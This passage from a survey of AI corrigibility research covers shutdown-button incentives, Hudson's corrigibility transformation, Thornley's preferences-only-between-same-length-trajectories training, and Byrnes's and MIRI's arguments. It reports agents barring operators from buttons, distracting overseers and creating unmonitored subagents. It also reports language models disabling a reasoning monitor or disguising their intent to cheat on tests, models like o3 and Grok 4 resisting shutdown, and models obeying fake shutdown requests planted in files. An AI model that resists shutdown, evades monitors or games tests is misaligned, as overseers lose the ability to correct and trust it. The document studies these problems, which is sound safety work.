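Even with that remedy, the method protects the off-switch only if doing nothing would lead to shutdown. Suppose the operators will press the button only if the robot starts a noisy drill. Doing nothing leaves the robot on, so it is penalized if it drills with the door open and the operators come in to shut it down. If it bars the door first, it stays on, its auxiliary values hardly change, and it can drill without penalty. The method therefore gives the robot a reason to keep the operators out. TurnTrout accepts that the method protects an off-switch only in a somewhat narrow range of situations and falls far short of robust corrigibility.

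Stuart Armstrong describes another gap in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). The penalty measures what the agent itself could achieve, so a powerful subagent can have large effects while the agent's own prospects stay the same. For example, one of his auxiliary rewards is for standing on a red button, and its value depends on the agent's distance from the button. A subagent could keep that value constant by holding the agent at the right distance. In an *Appendix* to the same series, he notes that a powerful subagent has many ways to fix the agent's expected rewards, making the penalty very low. Turner has argued that measuring the agent's ability to achieve its own main goal would rule out this strategy, because the agent can't become better at that goal while appearing not to.

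### A goal that assumes refusal and rewards acceptance

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* starts from almost any goal and builds a corrigible version of it. Holtman's balancing term, by comparison, has to calculate what an update is worth and cancel it out. Hudson lets the agent refuse the update, works out how good each action would be if it did, and then pays it slightly more for accepting. An update here means any change of goal, including shutdown. The construction has four steps:

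1. Attach a free choice to every action: the agent can refuse any update that arrives while it acts, or accept it.
2. For each action a in state s, calculate Q(s, a, refuse), the total discounted reward the original goal would give if the agent took a, refused updates and went on pursuing that goal.
3. Set the new reward to Q(s, a, refuse) if the agent refuses, and to Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if it accepts, where δ is a small positive bonus.
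4. Give later steps no weight, and pay the reward when the agent selects an action, before it carries the action out.

The first step lets the agent refuse without penalty, so it has no reason to cut a wire or distract an operator. That leaves one yes-or-no choice, which the bonus then reverses. The designer therefore doesn't have to list the other ways of resisting.

The paper's main example is a robot that must cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request, unless it first takes a detour to a button that disables the tile. In the paper's first experiment, the target is worth 32, each step reduces the value by 5%, the robot receives a request on an active tile with probability 0.9, and δ is 8. We can use these settings, assume that the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour 12, and treat each route as a single action.

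| Route | Response to a request | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | refuse | **21.2** | 21.2 |
| Direct | accept | 2.1 | **29.2** |
| Detour to the button | refuse | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Detour to the button | accept | 17.3 | 25.3 |

Under the original goal, the robot goes straight to the target and refuses shutdown. If the designers make refusal impossible, it takes the detour, because the detour is worth 17.3 and the direct route 2.1. After the transformation, it goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown. Any positive δ would give this result, because the bonus is the same on both routes. A large shutdown reward would give the robot a reason to keep stepping back onto the tile until it received a request.

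The fourth step is necessary because a robot that added up its rewards would lose about 29 for each step it missed, so it would have a reason to stay on. Q still includes the original goal's long-term planning, but the agent's reward doesn't depend on what happens next. Giving the reward before the action takes effect also prevents the agent from raising it by tampering, because any change would come after the reward had been given.

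Hudson calls a goal corrigible if guaranteeing that it survives every update would not change the agent's best actions. The main theorem shows that the transformed goal is corrigible in this sense and that, up to the first request for an update, the agent does as well at the original goal as an agent that pursues it directly. When updates never take effect, no other corrigible goal would make the agent do better at the original goal. Hudson also proves that the agent will let people interrupt an action halfway through. If the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, this is possible only for goals whose reward depends on the current state and the chosen action, and not on the outcome.

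In a known environment, the values in the table are fixed numbers, and Shah's construction could supply a full-history utility that favours the same policy. Hudson's method has the advantage that it calculates these values from the original goal in any environment, even if nobody knows the corrigible policy beforehand.

### What the transformation assumes

The theorem applies to updates that arrive through designated channels, which the designers must define. The agent has no reason to accept other changes, and the designers may not want it to, since a thief could also try to change its goal. The original goal must be "basic", meaning that it assigns no intrinsic value to which goal the agent has. An agent that wants never to change would still want that after the transformation. The performance comparison also assumes that the world responds the same way to agents with different goals. Hudson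 expects any departure from this assumption to help the corrigible agent, because people are more willing to cooperate with one.

Another assumption is that every other way of blocking updates reduces the agent's reward. If the detour were as short as the direct route, both would earn 29.2 with acceptance, and the robot might take either. If the detour were one step shorter, it would earn 30.3, and the robot would take it and disable the tile. The bonus can't prevent this, because the robot also collects it for agreeing to accept requests that can no longer arrive. Hudson acknowledges the tie in a footnote and advises designers to ensure that disrupting the update system reduces the agent's reward at least slightly. For the same reason, the agent won't give up 0.1 reward to repair a loose wire to its button, though it would under tailcalled's objective.

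The agent also plans as if it will refuse, so it ignores damage that only a sudden stop would cause. It would take the building's lift apart, like the robot that assumes nobody will press its button. Hudson replies that the original goal can cover caution and keeping people informed. Here, that goal would have to penalise every moment the lift is in pieces, because the damage from a sudden stop occurs only in runs that Q leaves out.

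For successors, Hudson adds the power to refuse updates on their behalf and a penalty for creating agents that lack the same property. The penalty exceeds any possible difference in Q, so creating such an agent is never worthwhile. But this assumes that the set of acts that create such agents is known. Hudson suggests that in the short term the set could include training a neural network on an incorrigible goal. The designer must then list forbidden acts, which the rest of the construction avoids.

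### Experiments on grids and with language models

Hudson tested the transformation on two grids and then on language models. The first grid had two tiles that shut the agent down with probability 0.9, and the agent could disable each with a button. Only one tile was a designated shutdown channel, and the agent could directly refuse only that tile's requests. The intended behaviour was to disable the other tile, walk to the target and accept any designated request on the way. Hudson trained small neural networks in five configurations, with 64 runs each: a standard learner, two learners with an extra reward of 2 or 128 for shutting down on request, one that could not refuse, and one with the transformed goal.

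With both tiles active, the transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89% of runs, close to the 90% in which a request would arrive. None of the other configurations reached 10%. The agents that couldn't refuse disabled the designated tile in 62.5% of runs, as the example predicts. When both tiles were already off, the transformed agents reached the target every time.

On the second grid, agents collected fruit for a reward of 1 each. Picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update to a policy that picks only ripe fruit. The standard learner picked these fruits and refused the update about 95% of the time. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid the supervised fruit, picking an average of 0.3 compared with the standard learner's 7.8. The transformed agents accepted updates 95% to 98% of the time, depending on how much fruit there was. Agents given an extra reward of 64 for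 each update accepted almost as often where fruit was plentiful (96%), but only 74% of the time where it was scarce.

Part of the difference between methods probably comes from how easily agents learn under each one. On the first grid, agents offered a reward of 128 for shutting down, four times the value of the target, accepted in only 9% of runs, though an optimal agent would have accepted. The transformation rewards acceptance at every step, whether or not a request arrives, so a network finds that reward much sooner. This is a practical advantage, but it means the experiments don't compare how an optimal agent would pursue each goal.

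For the language models, Hudson used 64 coding problems from ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specification, so a model can pass them only by cheating. Hudson prompted three models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, to cheat and warned them that their code wouldn't run if a monitor, which was a fourth model, detected in their reasoning that they intended to cheat. In one condition the models couldn't interfere with the monitor, in another they could disable it, and in the last they could disable it but had a goal based on the transformation.

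| Average over the three models | No way to disable the monitor | Could disable it | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated successfully | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Disguised their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The monitor caught nearly every attempt to cheat in all three conditions. Most of the disguised reasoning came from Kimi-K2.5, which tried it in 42% of cases when it couldn't disable the monitor and in 0.2% with the transformed goal. Even without that goal, GPT-OSS-120B often declined to disable the monitor, disabling it in only a third of cases.

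The fall from 73.4% to 1.0% is weak evidence for the transformation, because the prompt told the models to "act as though you will disable the monitor" but not to disable it. A model that was just following instructions would produce the same figure. The change in disguised reasoning is more informative. All three prompts mentioned that disguise could help, and none forbade it, yet the models with the transformed goal reasoned openly, as they would if the monitor were off. But nobody in this experiment calculated a Q, gave the models a bonus or changed their training. Hudson leaves training a language model on the transformed goal to future work.

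## Preferences only between histories of the same length

Each design so far starts from a utility or reward function and adjusts it until the agent leaves its button alone. In 2024, Elliott Thornley instead assumed only a few things about agents' preferences and asked which agents will interfere with their buttons. The agents in his theorem have preferences over full histories and over lotteries, which assign probabilities to possible histories.

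The agent can leave its button alone, try to prevent a press, or press the button itself. We can use the probabilities of the button example, so that a press has probability 0.3, 0 or 0.9, but here interference is free. The agent's action changes only the chance of a press, and has no effect on what happens after a press or without one. As Thorstad restates it, the theorem has six premises:

1. Menu-independence: the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
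2. Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Monotonicity: if it prefers X to Y, it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.
4. Indifference to shifted probability: it doesn't care about moving probability between lotteries that it ranks as equal.
5. Backward induction: it predicts its own later choices, and judges each action now by the lottery that would result.
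6. Indifference to attempted button manipulation: histories that differ only in what the agent did to the button are equally good.

Let U be the lottery that follows if nobody presses the button, and P the lottery that follows a press. Suppose the agent prefers U to P. U has three versions, one for each first action, which differ only in what the agent did to the button. By the sixth and fourth premises, the agent ranks all three equally, and the same holds for P. By backward induction, leaving the button alone gives a 0.3 chance of P and a 0.7 chance of U, preventing a press gives U for certain, and pressing gives a 0.9 chance of P. By monotonicity, the agent ranks the certain U highest, and by transitivity, it doesn't matter which version of U or P each action leads to. The agent therefore reliably prevents the press. If it prefers P to U, then by the same steps it reliably presses the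 button.

The premises don't require the agent to maximise expected utility, or even to be able to compare every pair of lotteries, so the theorem leaves open whether a useful agent must prefer U to P or P to U. Thornley's second theorem shows that it usually must if its preferences are also complete, meaning that it likes at least one of any two lotteries as much as the other. For example, an agent might discover between 0 and 5 facts in a run, and prefer more facts to fewer both among short runs and among long ones. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete and it prefers neither run in a pair, it must rank them equal. Each short run can equal at most one long run, so there are at most 6 ties. In the remaining pairs, of which there are at least 30, the agent has a reason to prevent or cause a press.

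A third theorem covers cases where the agent must give something up to interfere with the shutdown button. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and is indifferent between shutting down after the first step and idling through the second. It then prefers discovering nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second to discovering 50 at the first and then being shut down. So it will give up 50 facts at the first step to prevent the button from being pressed, and a more patient agent would give up more.

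### Minding what happened to the button

A full-history utility can violate the sixth premise, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. The utility that gives zero to every history containing "disable" violates it, because it ranks "leave, no press, work" above "disable, no press, work".

Thornley doubts that training could produce this aversion reliably. He worries that it would be too narrow. Suppose trainers lower an agent's reward whenever it blocks a person's way to the button, until it stops. The agent may have learned to leave the button under human control, or only to avoid standing in doorways. A capable agent could also make threats, build a decoy button, recruit other agents, or create a version of itself that ignores the signal, and no simple formula describes what these actions have in common. He also worries that the aversion would be too weak, so that it would hold throughout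 training but fail when the agent meets a larger opportunity than any it has seen.

The second worry doesn't affect the zero-if-disabled utility as written, because every history that gets zero ranks below every other history, whatever payoff it contains. But trainers who adjust a network by reward can't specify its utility function directly, and nobody can currently read off how strong a learned aversion is.

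Thorstad argues that the theorem leaves out the most important moment, when a person asks the agent to stop. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk than drop it, but prefers to drop it once he has told it to. In his enriched model, a human may first request shutdown, and the agent then decides what to do about the button.

The request can change the agent's beliefs. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0, so the agent prefers to carry on. If, after the request, it believes that carrying on has a 0.2 chance of causing a disaster worth −100, then carrying on is worth 0.8 · 10 − 0.2 · 100 = −12. The agent now prefers to be stopped, and Thornley's theorem implies that it will cause the shutdown. The request also becomes part of the history. An agent that cares about human wishes can be indifferent between "prevent" and "press" when nobody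 has asked for anything, and still rank "request, press" above "request, prevent". Such an agent violates the sixth premise even if nobody trained it to have a special aversion to touching buttons.

Thorstad objects to using the theorem to predict catastrophe, and that objection holds. Anyone who makes that prediction has to argue that agents will badly misunderstand human wishes, or be indifferent to them, even when people state them emphatically. His reply is less reassuring for a designer, because people want a working button in case the agent has learned the wrong goal, and Carey's system with a flipped sign shows how a faulty agent can draw the wrong lesson from a request. The enriched model also begins with the request, so it doesn't cover an agent that distracts the operator before the request is made. The compliance term of Benavoli and colleagues has the same limitation.

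### Gaps in place of ties

Thornley's own remedy keeps the sixth premise and drops completeness. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is a history, and its length is the time until the agent shuts down. The agent has preferences between many pairs of histories of the same length, which make it good at its task, but it has no preferences between histories of different lengths. The first theorem then does not apply, because it requires an agent that either prefers the shutdown button to be pressed or prefers it not to be.

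No single utility function over all histories can represent such preferences. Suppose a short run yields 1 or 3 coins and a long run yields 2 or 6. The agent prefers 3 coins to 1 among the short runs, and has no preference between any short run and any long one. A utility function would have to assign "short, 3" the same number as "long, 2", and "long, 2" the same number as "short, 1". The two short runs would then be equal, but the agent prefers the one with 3 coins. We can describe the agent with one utility function for short runs and another for long runs, but its preferences don't set an exchange rate between them.

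Preferences like these are incomplete, and the missing comparisons are called preferential gaps. Unlike indifference, a preferential gap usually remains after a small improvement to one option. For example, someone indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one adds a pound a week to its pay, but someone torn between nursing and carpentry will usually still be torn if carpentry pays a pound a week more.

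Preferential gaps have an advantage over a fixed reward for being stopped. If the task's value changes, the fixed reward no longer matches it, but an agent with a gap between short and long runs still has no preference between them.

Experiments have to identify a gap from the agent's behaviour. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as preferring X to Y if it would always choose X, and as lacking a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. An agent that satisfies POST and knows exactly what each action leads to will therefore pick a length at random and then take the best history of that length. An expected-utility maximiser has no reason to do this, even when its options have equal expected utility.

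### How neutrality is meant to follow

Outside such tidy cases, an agent's actions give it some chance of a short run and some chance of a long one. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, leads to a rule he calls Neutrality+. Let X and Y be two lotteries that give some chance to each of the same finite set of lengths. The agent chooses X over Y whenever

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l), summed over the lengths l.

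Here u(X | l) is the utility the agent expects from X if the run has length l. The probabilities of the lengths no longer appear. Roughly, this is because an agent with no preference between a short history and a long one gains nothing when probability moves from one to the other, so it judges X only by how good the run is at each length.

In the button example, suppose disabling the button leaves a 0.001 chance of a press, so both lengths stay possible. Interfering still subtracts 1.

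| First action | Probability of a press | Utility if pressed | Utility if not pressed | Sum | Ordinary expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0.3 | 0 | 10 | **10** | 7 |
| Disable | 0.001 | −1 | 9 | **8** | 8.99 |
| Provoke | 0.9 | −1 | 9 | **8** | 0 |

An ordinary maximiser disables the button, but the neutral agent leaves it alone no matter how much utility the task provides. The rule covers methods of interference that nobody thought to forbid, provided they lower the agent's utility at some length without raising it at another. If interference doesn't lower utility, all three sums are 10 and the rule doesn't determine which option the agent takes. The agent also won't repair a loose wire to its button, because a repair that subtracts 0.1 lowers the sum to 9.8.

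Adding up utilities from histories of different lengths also reintroduces a kind of exchange rate between them. If an action gains 2 in a short history and loses 3 in a long one, the agent's choice depends on how the designer has scaled the two utility functions. Cullen and colleagues note that the designer has to set these scales carefully when there are infinitely many possible lengths.

They describe a neutral agent as acting like a maximiser that is certain it can't affect the probability of shutdown at each step, like a person who plans while certain that she can't influence when she dies. This description fits the button example, but it doesn't match the formula for the robot that can build an arm to press its button exactly when its task is about to fail. The task succeeds half the time and is worth 10 only if the robot finishes it, and half of all runs end in a press with or without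 the arm. Without the arm, the expected value is 0 for a pressed run and 5 for an unpressed one, for a total of 5. With the arm, every unpressed run is a success. Even if the arm subtracts 1 from every run, the total is −1 + 9 = 8, so the robot builds it. A robot that was certain it couldn't affect the press would expect no benefit from the arm. Taken literally, the formula brings back the incentive to manage the news that the 2015 compensating term created, because both calculate the value of a run from the cases in which a press did or didn't happen.

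Rubi Hudson raises a different objection in *Corrigibility Transformation*, that the agent treats a very small chance of persisting through a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. Suppose the operators have pressed the button, and the shutdown has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. The agent has one step left. It can save its results, which is worth 1 if the run ends now, or prepare the next job, which is worth 5 if the run continues. The agent adds up these values without weighting them by probability, so it compares 1 with 5 and prepares the next job. With the weighting, saving the results would be worth almost 1 and preparing the next job 0.000005. The agent isn't sacrificing anything in order to make its survival more likely, so it doesn't resist shutdown in Thornley's sense, but it doesn't shut down well. A designer could correct this case by giving long runs less weight, though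 that would distort the agent's choices in ordinary cases, where long runs are likely.

POST alone also places few constraints on successors. In the discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, a later write-up of the experiments by Cullen and colleagues, one participant conceded that an agent would build subagents if this looked good enough at every length. The reply gave two reasons for optimism. First, an agent that simply copies itself produces neutral copies, whereas making a capable copy that isn't neutral would require a separate training process. Second, since the agent won't give anything up to avoid an early shutdown, it won't give anything up to hide its subagents from the operators either. The second reason assumes that hiding them always requires giving something up.

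### Can a trader exploit the gaps?

A long-standing objection to incomplete preferences is that a series of individually acceptable trades can leave an agent with something it likes less than what it had. Suppose an agent holds a plan for a short run with 3 coins. A trader offers to swap it for a plan for a long run with 2 coins, and then to swap that for a plan for a short run with 1 coin. The agent has no preference at either step. If it independently accepts each swap with probability 1/2, it has a 1/4 chance of accepting both and ending up with two fewer coins in a run of the same length.

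*There are no coherence theorems*, the essay that disputed the argument from lost pennies, describes a policy that avoids this. The agent never chooses an option that it prefers less than one it turned down earlier. It may still give up a short run with 3 coins for the long run, but it then refuses a short run with 1 coin. The agent has to remember the options it turned down, and each one restricts its later choices a little more, but its preferences stay incomplete.

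Neutrality+ also limits such trades. It assigns a single number to each lottery over the same set of lengths, and an agent that follows that number can't be led through a series of trades that brings it back to where it started or leaves it with a worse lottery. If every action leaves some chance of every length, the trader never gets an opportunity to exploit the agent. The objection therefore doesn't show that the agent must lose, but a designer has to check how the agent behaves over a series of choices, because preferences that are harmless in a single choice can do damage in combination.

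### Paying less for repetition

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a way to train for these preferences, which they call Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same small environment many times in a row. It can't observe or remember which lengths it chose before, but the reward depends on them. For collecting a coin of value c in the i-th run of the series, it gets

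λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m.

Here a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, and k is the number of lengths available. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, so a larger exponent means a smaller reward. m is the total value the agent could have collected at its chosen length. Dividing by m gives a perfect short run the same reward as a perfect long one.

With two possible lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that always collects everything it can gets a reward of 1 in the first run. If it repeats that length in the second run, the exponent is 1 − 1/2 and the reward is about 0.949. If it switches, the exponent is −1/2 and the reward is about 1.054. An agent with a memory would therefore alternate. Without a memory, an agent that always picks the longer length has an expected total reward of about 1.949 over the two runs, while one that picks by tossing a coin has about 2.001.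 Thornley and colleagues prove that, in any series of more than one run, a policy with the highest expected reward chooses every length equally often and does as well as possible at each.

In tests on gridworlds, small grids where an agent moves one cell at a time, simple agents trained with the method learned both habits. Those agents kept a separate estimate for each situation and trained on one grid, so the result doesn't show whether the habits would carry over to new situations.

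Cullen and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others. In a typical grid, shutdown comes after two moves unless the agent steps on a button that delays it. The researchers score an agent on two measures. "Neutrality" is the entropy of its choice of run length, which is 1 bit for an even split between two lengths and 0 if it always picks the same one. "Usefulness" is the share of coins it collects out of those it could reach in a run of the length it chose.

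| Training | Usefulness on new grids | Neutrality on new grids |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

PPO and A2C are two standard learning algorithms. The higher usefulness surprised the researchers. Agents with the ordinary reward did better on the grids they had trained on, so the researchers suggest that choosing randomly helps keep an agent from memorising its training grids. A neutrality of 0.75 is further from an even split than it sounds, since an agent choosing between two lengths gets about that score when it picks one of them 79% of the time.

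*Towards shutdownable agents* reports tests on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each training question offered a good and a bad option for a short run, and another good and bad option for a long run. After training, both models split their choices almost evenly between the two good options on a new kind of task.

The more demanding test used 500 questions in which a model could make a later shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score at each run length. This trade raised its expected score. For instance, a model might have equal chances of scoring 2 in a short run and 10 in a long one, for an average of 6. By accepting scores of 1 and 9 instead, it could raise the chance of the long run to 0.9 and its average to 8.2. A neutral model should decline every time. The models' training had not included questions about chances.

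| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing a long run | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Questions on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

This is evidence that the training carries over, since a model that had merely become more random would have moved towards 0.5, and both moved past it or away from it. The results still fall short of the theory, in which a neutral agent never pays. A model that pays with probability 0.3 on each of ten independent occasions will pay at least once 97% of the time. Llama also went beyond neutrality, becoming reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have raised its score at both lengths. In an earlier test, a smaller Llama model could get a longer run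 by influencing a human overseer, and the share of cases in which it did so fell from 91% to 47%.

The neutrality score shows little by itself. Before training, Llama scored 0.709, not far below the trained gridworld agents, yet it gave something up to influence its shutdown in two out of five cases.

The argument for training this preference rather than an aversion to touching the button is that a computer can measure the length of a run, so trainers don't have to recognise every kind of manipulation to reward the agent correctly. Cullen and colleagues also hope that this simple condition will generalise better than full agreement with human values, and they plan comparisons to test this. So far they have compared DReST with ordinary rewards and untrained models, but not with an agent trained to dislike manipulation.

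### Runs of length two and five

Thorstad objects that neutrality reduces performance too much. In his example, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent steps on the delay button. Suppose the agent can collect one coin in two steps and two coins in five. An ordinary agent extends the run and gets both coins. A neutral agent extends it half the time, for an average of 1.5 coins. Both agents score 1 for usefulness, because each collects every coin available at the length it chose. If the longer run offers 100 coins, the ordinary agent gets 100 and the neutral one averages 50.5, and the difference grows without limit as the longer run offers more coins.

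He compares the neutral agent to a man who reasons that either the state will jail him for not paying his taxes or it won't, and that he's better off keeping the money in both cases. The man treats whether he is jailed as fixed, though it depends on whether he pays.

With two lengths and certain outcomes, the neutral agent collects at least half of what the best policy would. Under Neutrality+, it can fall much further short. Suppose the delay button works with probability 0.99, and that without it the run still has a 0.01 chance of lasting five steps. If the agent goes to the button and the run ends early, it misses the first coin. The sum over the two lengths is then 1 + 100 = 101 for ignoring the button and 0 + 100 = 100 for going to it, so the agent never goes. Its expected total is 0.99 · 1 + 0.01 · 100 = 1.99 coins, compared with 99 if it went to the button.

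Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one, which would count only coins. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense too. A person who can't influence her lifespan would still train for a career and save for old age. Similarly, if the operators decide how long a neutral agent runs, it works as well as it can at every length they might choose. It is less useful for tasks where it has to keep itself running. For example, if a flat battery counts as the end of a run, a neutral robot won't interrupt its work to recharge. Thorstad is right that this is a drawback, but it's hard to see how to avoid it by the same method, because an agent that gives up a coin to lengthen its run in the grid has exactly the preference that would make it give up a coin to delay a press.

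### What current models do when told to stop

Thorstad also uses experiments to judge how large a problem shutdown resistance is. The largest study he discusses, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, found a way to carry on in 88% to 95% of runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 resisted in 0% of runs and o3 in 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then found that three leading models complied every time once the instruction also explained how to shut down. Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions.

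Newer models mostly stop when told to. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) tested seven models by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of coding tasks and of real conversations with developers. Each model had a way to check that the request came from its operator. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in the developer conversations. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, at 11.7%. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and carried on anyway, often to finish the task.

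Without the check, failures rose for every model on at least one set of tasks. The failure rate of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0% to 23% on the second set. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in files the models were reading, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. A low rate of resistance can therefore mean that a model obeys shutdown requests from anyone.

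None of this confirms or refutes Thornley's theorem, which concerns what an agent does if it prefers one lottery to another. A model that keeps working after being asked to stop may prefer to finish the task, doubt that the request is genuine, or follow the instruction it received first, and we can't tell which from the reasons it writes down. These tests also begin after somebody has asked the model to stop, so they measure whether it obeys. The agent in the theorem acts earlier, when it can still change the probability that the shutdown button is pressed, and an agent that always obeys requests to stop may already have made sure that it receives few of them. The questions about giving something up to influence shutdown are closer to the theorem because they vary the chances and the payoffs separately, but they only require a model to pick an answer from a list.

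## Goals about the course of action: usefulness and survival under self-modification

Thornley's training method tries to make an agent neutral about when it shuts down. In 2021, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes took the opposite approach and proposed an agent that cares whether people stay in charge of it. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, he sketches a machine that makes paperclips. It considers many plans and does three things with each:

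1. It judges how well the plan fits the concept "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips".
2. It judges how well the plan fits the concept "the humans will remain in control".
3. It combines the two scores, perhaps as a weighted average, and picks the plan with the best total.

The paperclip score depends only on the final outcome, while the control score depends on the whole course of the plan. He chose "remain" over "end up" to rule out plans in which the agent seizes control now and returns it later.

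One commenter saw no real difference between goals about the course of action and goals about future states, since being in control at every future moment is also a fact about the future. Byrnes answered that the timing matters. An agent that cares about the years 3000 and 4000 still cares only about future states if both dates fall long after it has carried out its plan. His control score also counts what happens while the agent carries out the plan.

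In the button example, suppose the control score runs from 0 to 10. Leaving the button alone scores 7 for the task and 10 for control, while disabling it scores 9 for the task and 0 for control. With equal weights the averages are 8.5 and 4.5, so the agent leaves the button alone. It does the same for any weight on control above 1/6. The agent would also repair a loose wire, because a dead button lowers the control score.

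An average, like any finite weighting, still lets a large enough task value outweigh a low control score. If the task is worth 100, the weight on control has to exceed 0.74 to prevent this. Multiplying the two scores avoids the problem, because any plan with a control score of 0 then gets a total of 0.

### What the accepted correction changes

Byrnes presented his sketch as a departure from the research of the 2010s, which he saw as a search for a suitable utility function over future states. A commenter pointed out that the indifference methods had always used histories, and Byrnes agreed and added a note to the essay. Earlier researchers had therefore already scored the course of action with a formula, and Byrnes's new contribution was to use a learned concept instead.

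Byrnes's example of such a concept is "going to the football game", which combines what a person does now, what she will do later, and what she expects during and after the game. He expects future systems to learn concepts like this from books and videos, as people do. If a strange plan fit some of the associations that make up a concept but not others, the agent could lower the plan's score or ask a person about it. He calls this a hard and open problem. He also says he wouldn't bet his life that "the humans remain in control" is exactly the right concept, and suggests combining it with others, such as "I'm being helpful".

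Byrnes keeps the paperclip score because he thinks an agent with no goals about the distant future would be too weak to do original research or invent important technologies. He concedes that an agent that cares only about paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about control. He thinks any restraint has this drawback. For example, an AI that wants people to flourish is less powerful than one that is free to remove oxygen from the atmosphere to keep its factories from rusting.

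### The claim that corrigibility is "anti-natural"

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that corrigibility is "anti-natural", meaning it conflicts with the kind of planning that makes an agent effective. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, restated the argument in *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”* (2025), part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

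MIRI argues that most goals are easier to achieve if nobody changes them. A person offered a pill that would make her enjoy murder will refuse it because she objects to the murders now, even though she would be happy with her new tastes afterwards. MIRI also argues that solving a hard problem means finding ways round obstacles, including any safeguard that gets in the way of the task. Designers can try to make the agent suspend its problem-solving whenever they want to correct it, but MIRI expects such exceptions to be fragile. It concludes that trying to make an agent both very capable and very corrigible will probably ruin one or both properties.

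More of MIRI's material appears in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025), a forum post. MIRI held workshops on the shutdown problem with mathematicians, including a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and nobody came up with a really good idea. MIRI concedes that this isn't conclusive, since the world has put far more effort into string theory. But it maintains that difficulties in toy models point to difficulties in real systems. It compares a designer without a precise account of corrigibility to someone who knows that 2 + 7 = 9 and 12 + 4 = 16 but has no general idea of addition. That person would struggle to choose training examples for addition, or to test whether a system had learned it.

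Some commenters on the post rejected the theory behind the toy models. One argued that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms describe people, companies and language models badly, partly because the axioms don't account for the resources that computation uses. Another replied that the theory was still the best available.

The workshops are evidence that a short formula is hard to find. They don't show that coherence rules out corrigible behaviour, because every deterministic policy is optimal for some utility function over full histories. MIRI's point about obstacles is a more serious problem for Byrnes's proposal, because his agent also searches for plans that score well on its task.

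### A demand for a toy model

One critic thought Byrnes's proposal was too abstract to assess. The critic argued that if "the humans remain in control" is a coherent idea, Byrnes should be able to invent a simple environment and write the idea as a mathematical function for it. Others could then look for plans that score well but that nobody would want. The critic suspected that MIRI had already tried something similar in more detail and found that it failed.

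Byrnes replied that nobody knows how to formalise a concept like "going to the football game", though human brains plainly use it. He added that he wouldn't publish a formalisation if he had one, because he thought it would be dangerous. He also said the critic had mistaken his purpose, which was to answer a claim that this line of research is doomed. He compared this to rebutting an argument that a certain strategy can never prove the Riemann hypothesis, which someone can do without being able to carry out the strategy.

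This is a fair reply to an impossibility claim, but it gives a designer nothing to test. The demand is also easier to meet than the exchange suggests, at least for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt's counterfactual definition is already formal, and they show that it implies people keep their autonomy, although it allows some manipulation.

### Searching for gaps in the control score

The same critic worried that the part of the agent that seeks outcomes would find the gaps in the other part. Suppose the two scores are multiplied and the robot can distract its operator, as in the earlier example. If it distracts her, it expects a task score of 9, and its control concept gives the plan 8 out of 10 because she still has a working button, so the product is 72. Leaving the button alone scores 7 for the task and 10 for control, so the product is 70. The robot therefore distracts her, and it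 doesn't regard this as cheating because the plan is better by its own scores.

More search makes such errors more likely to matter. Suppose the control concept misclassifies one in every 1,000 harmful plans as acceptable, and that its errors are independent. An agent that considers ten harmful plans has about a 1% chance of finding a misclassified one, while an agent that considers 10,000 is almost certain to find one. If harmful plans also do better at the task, the agent will tend to choose the misclassified ones.

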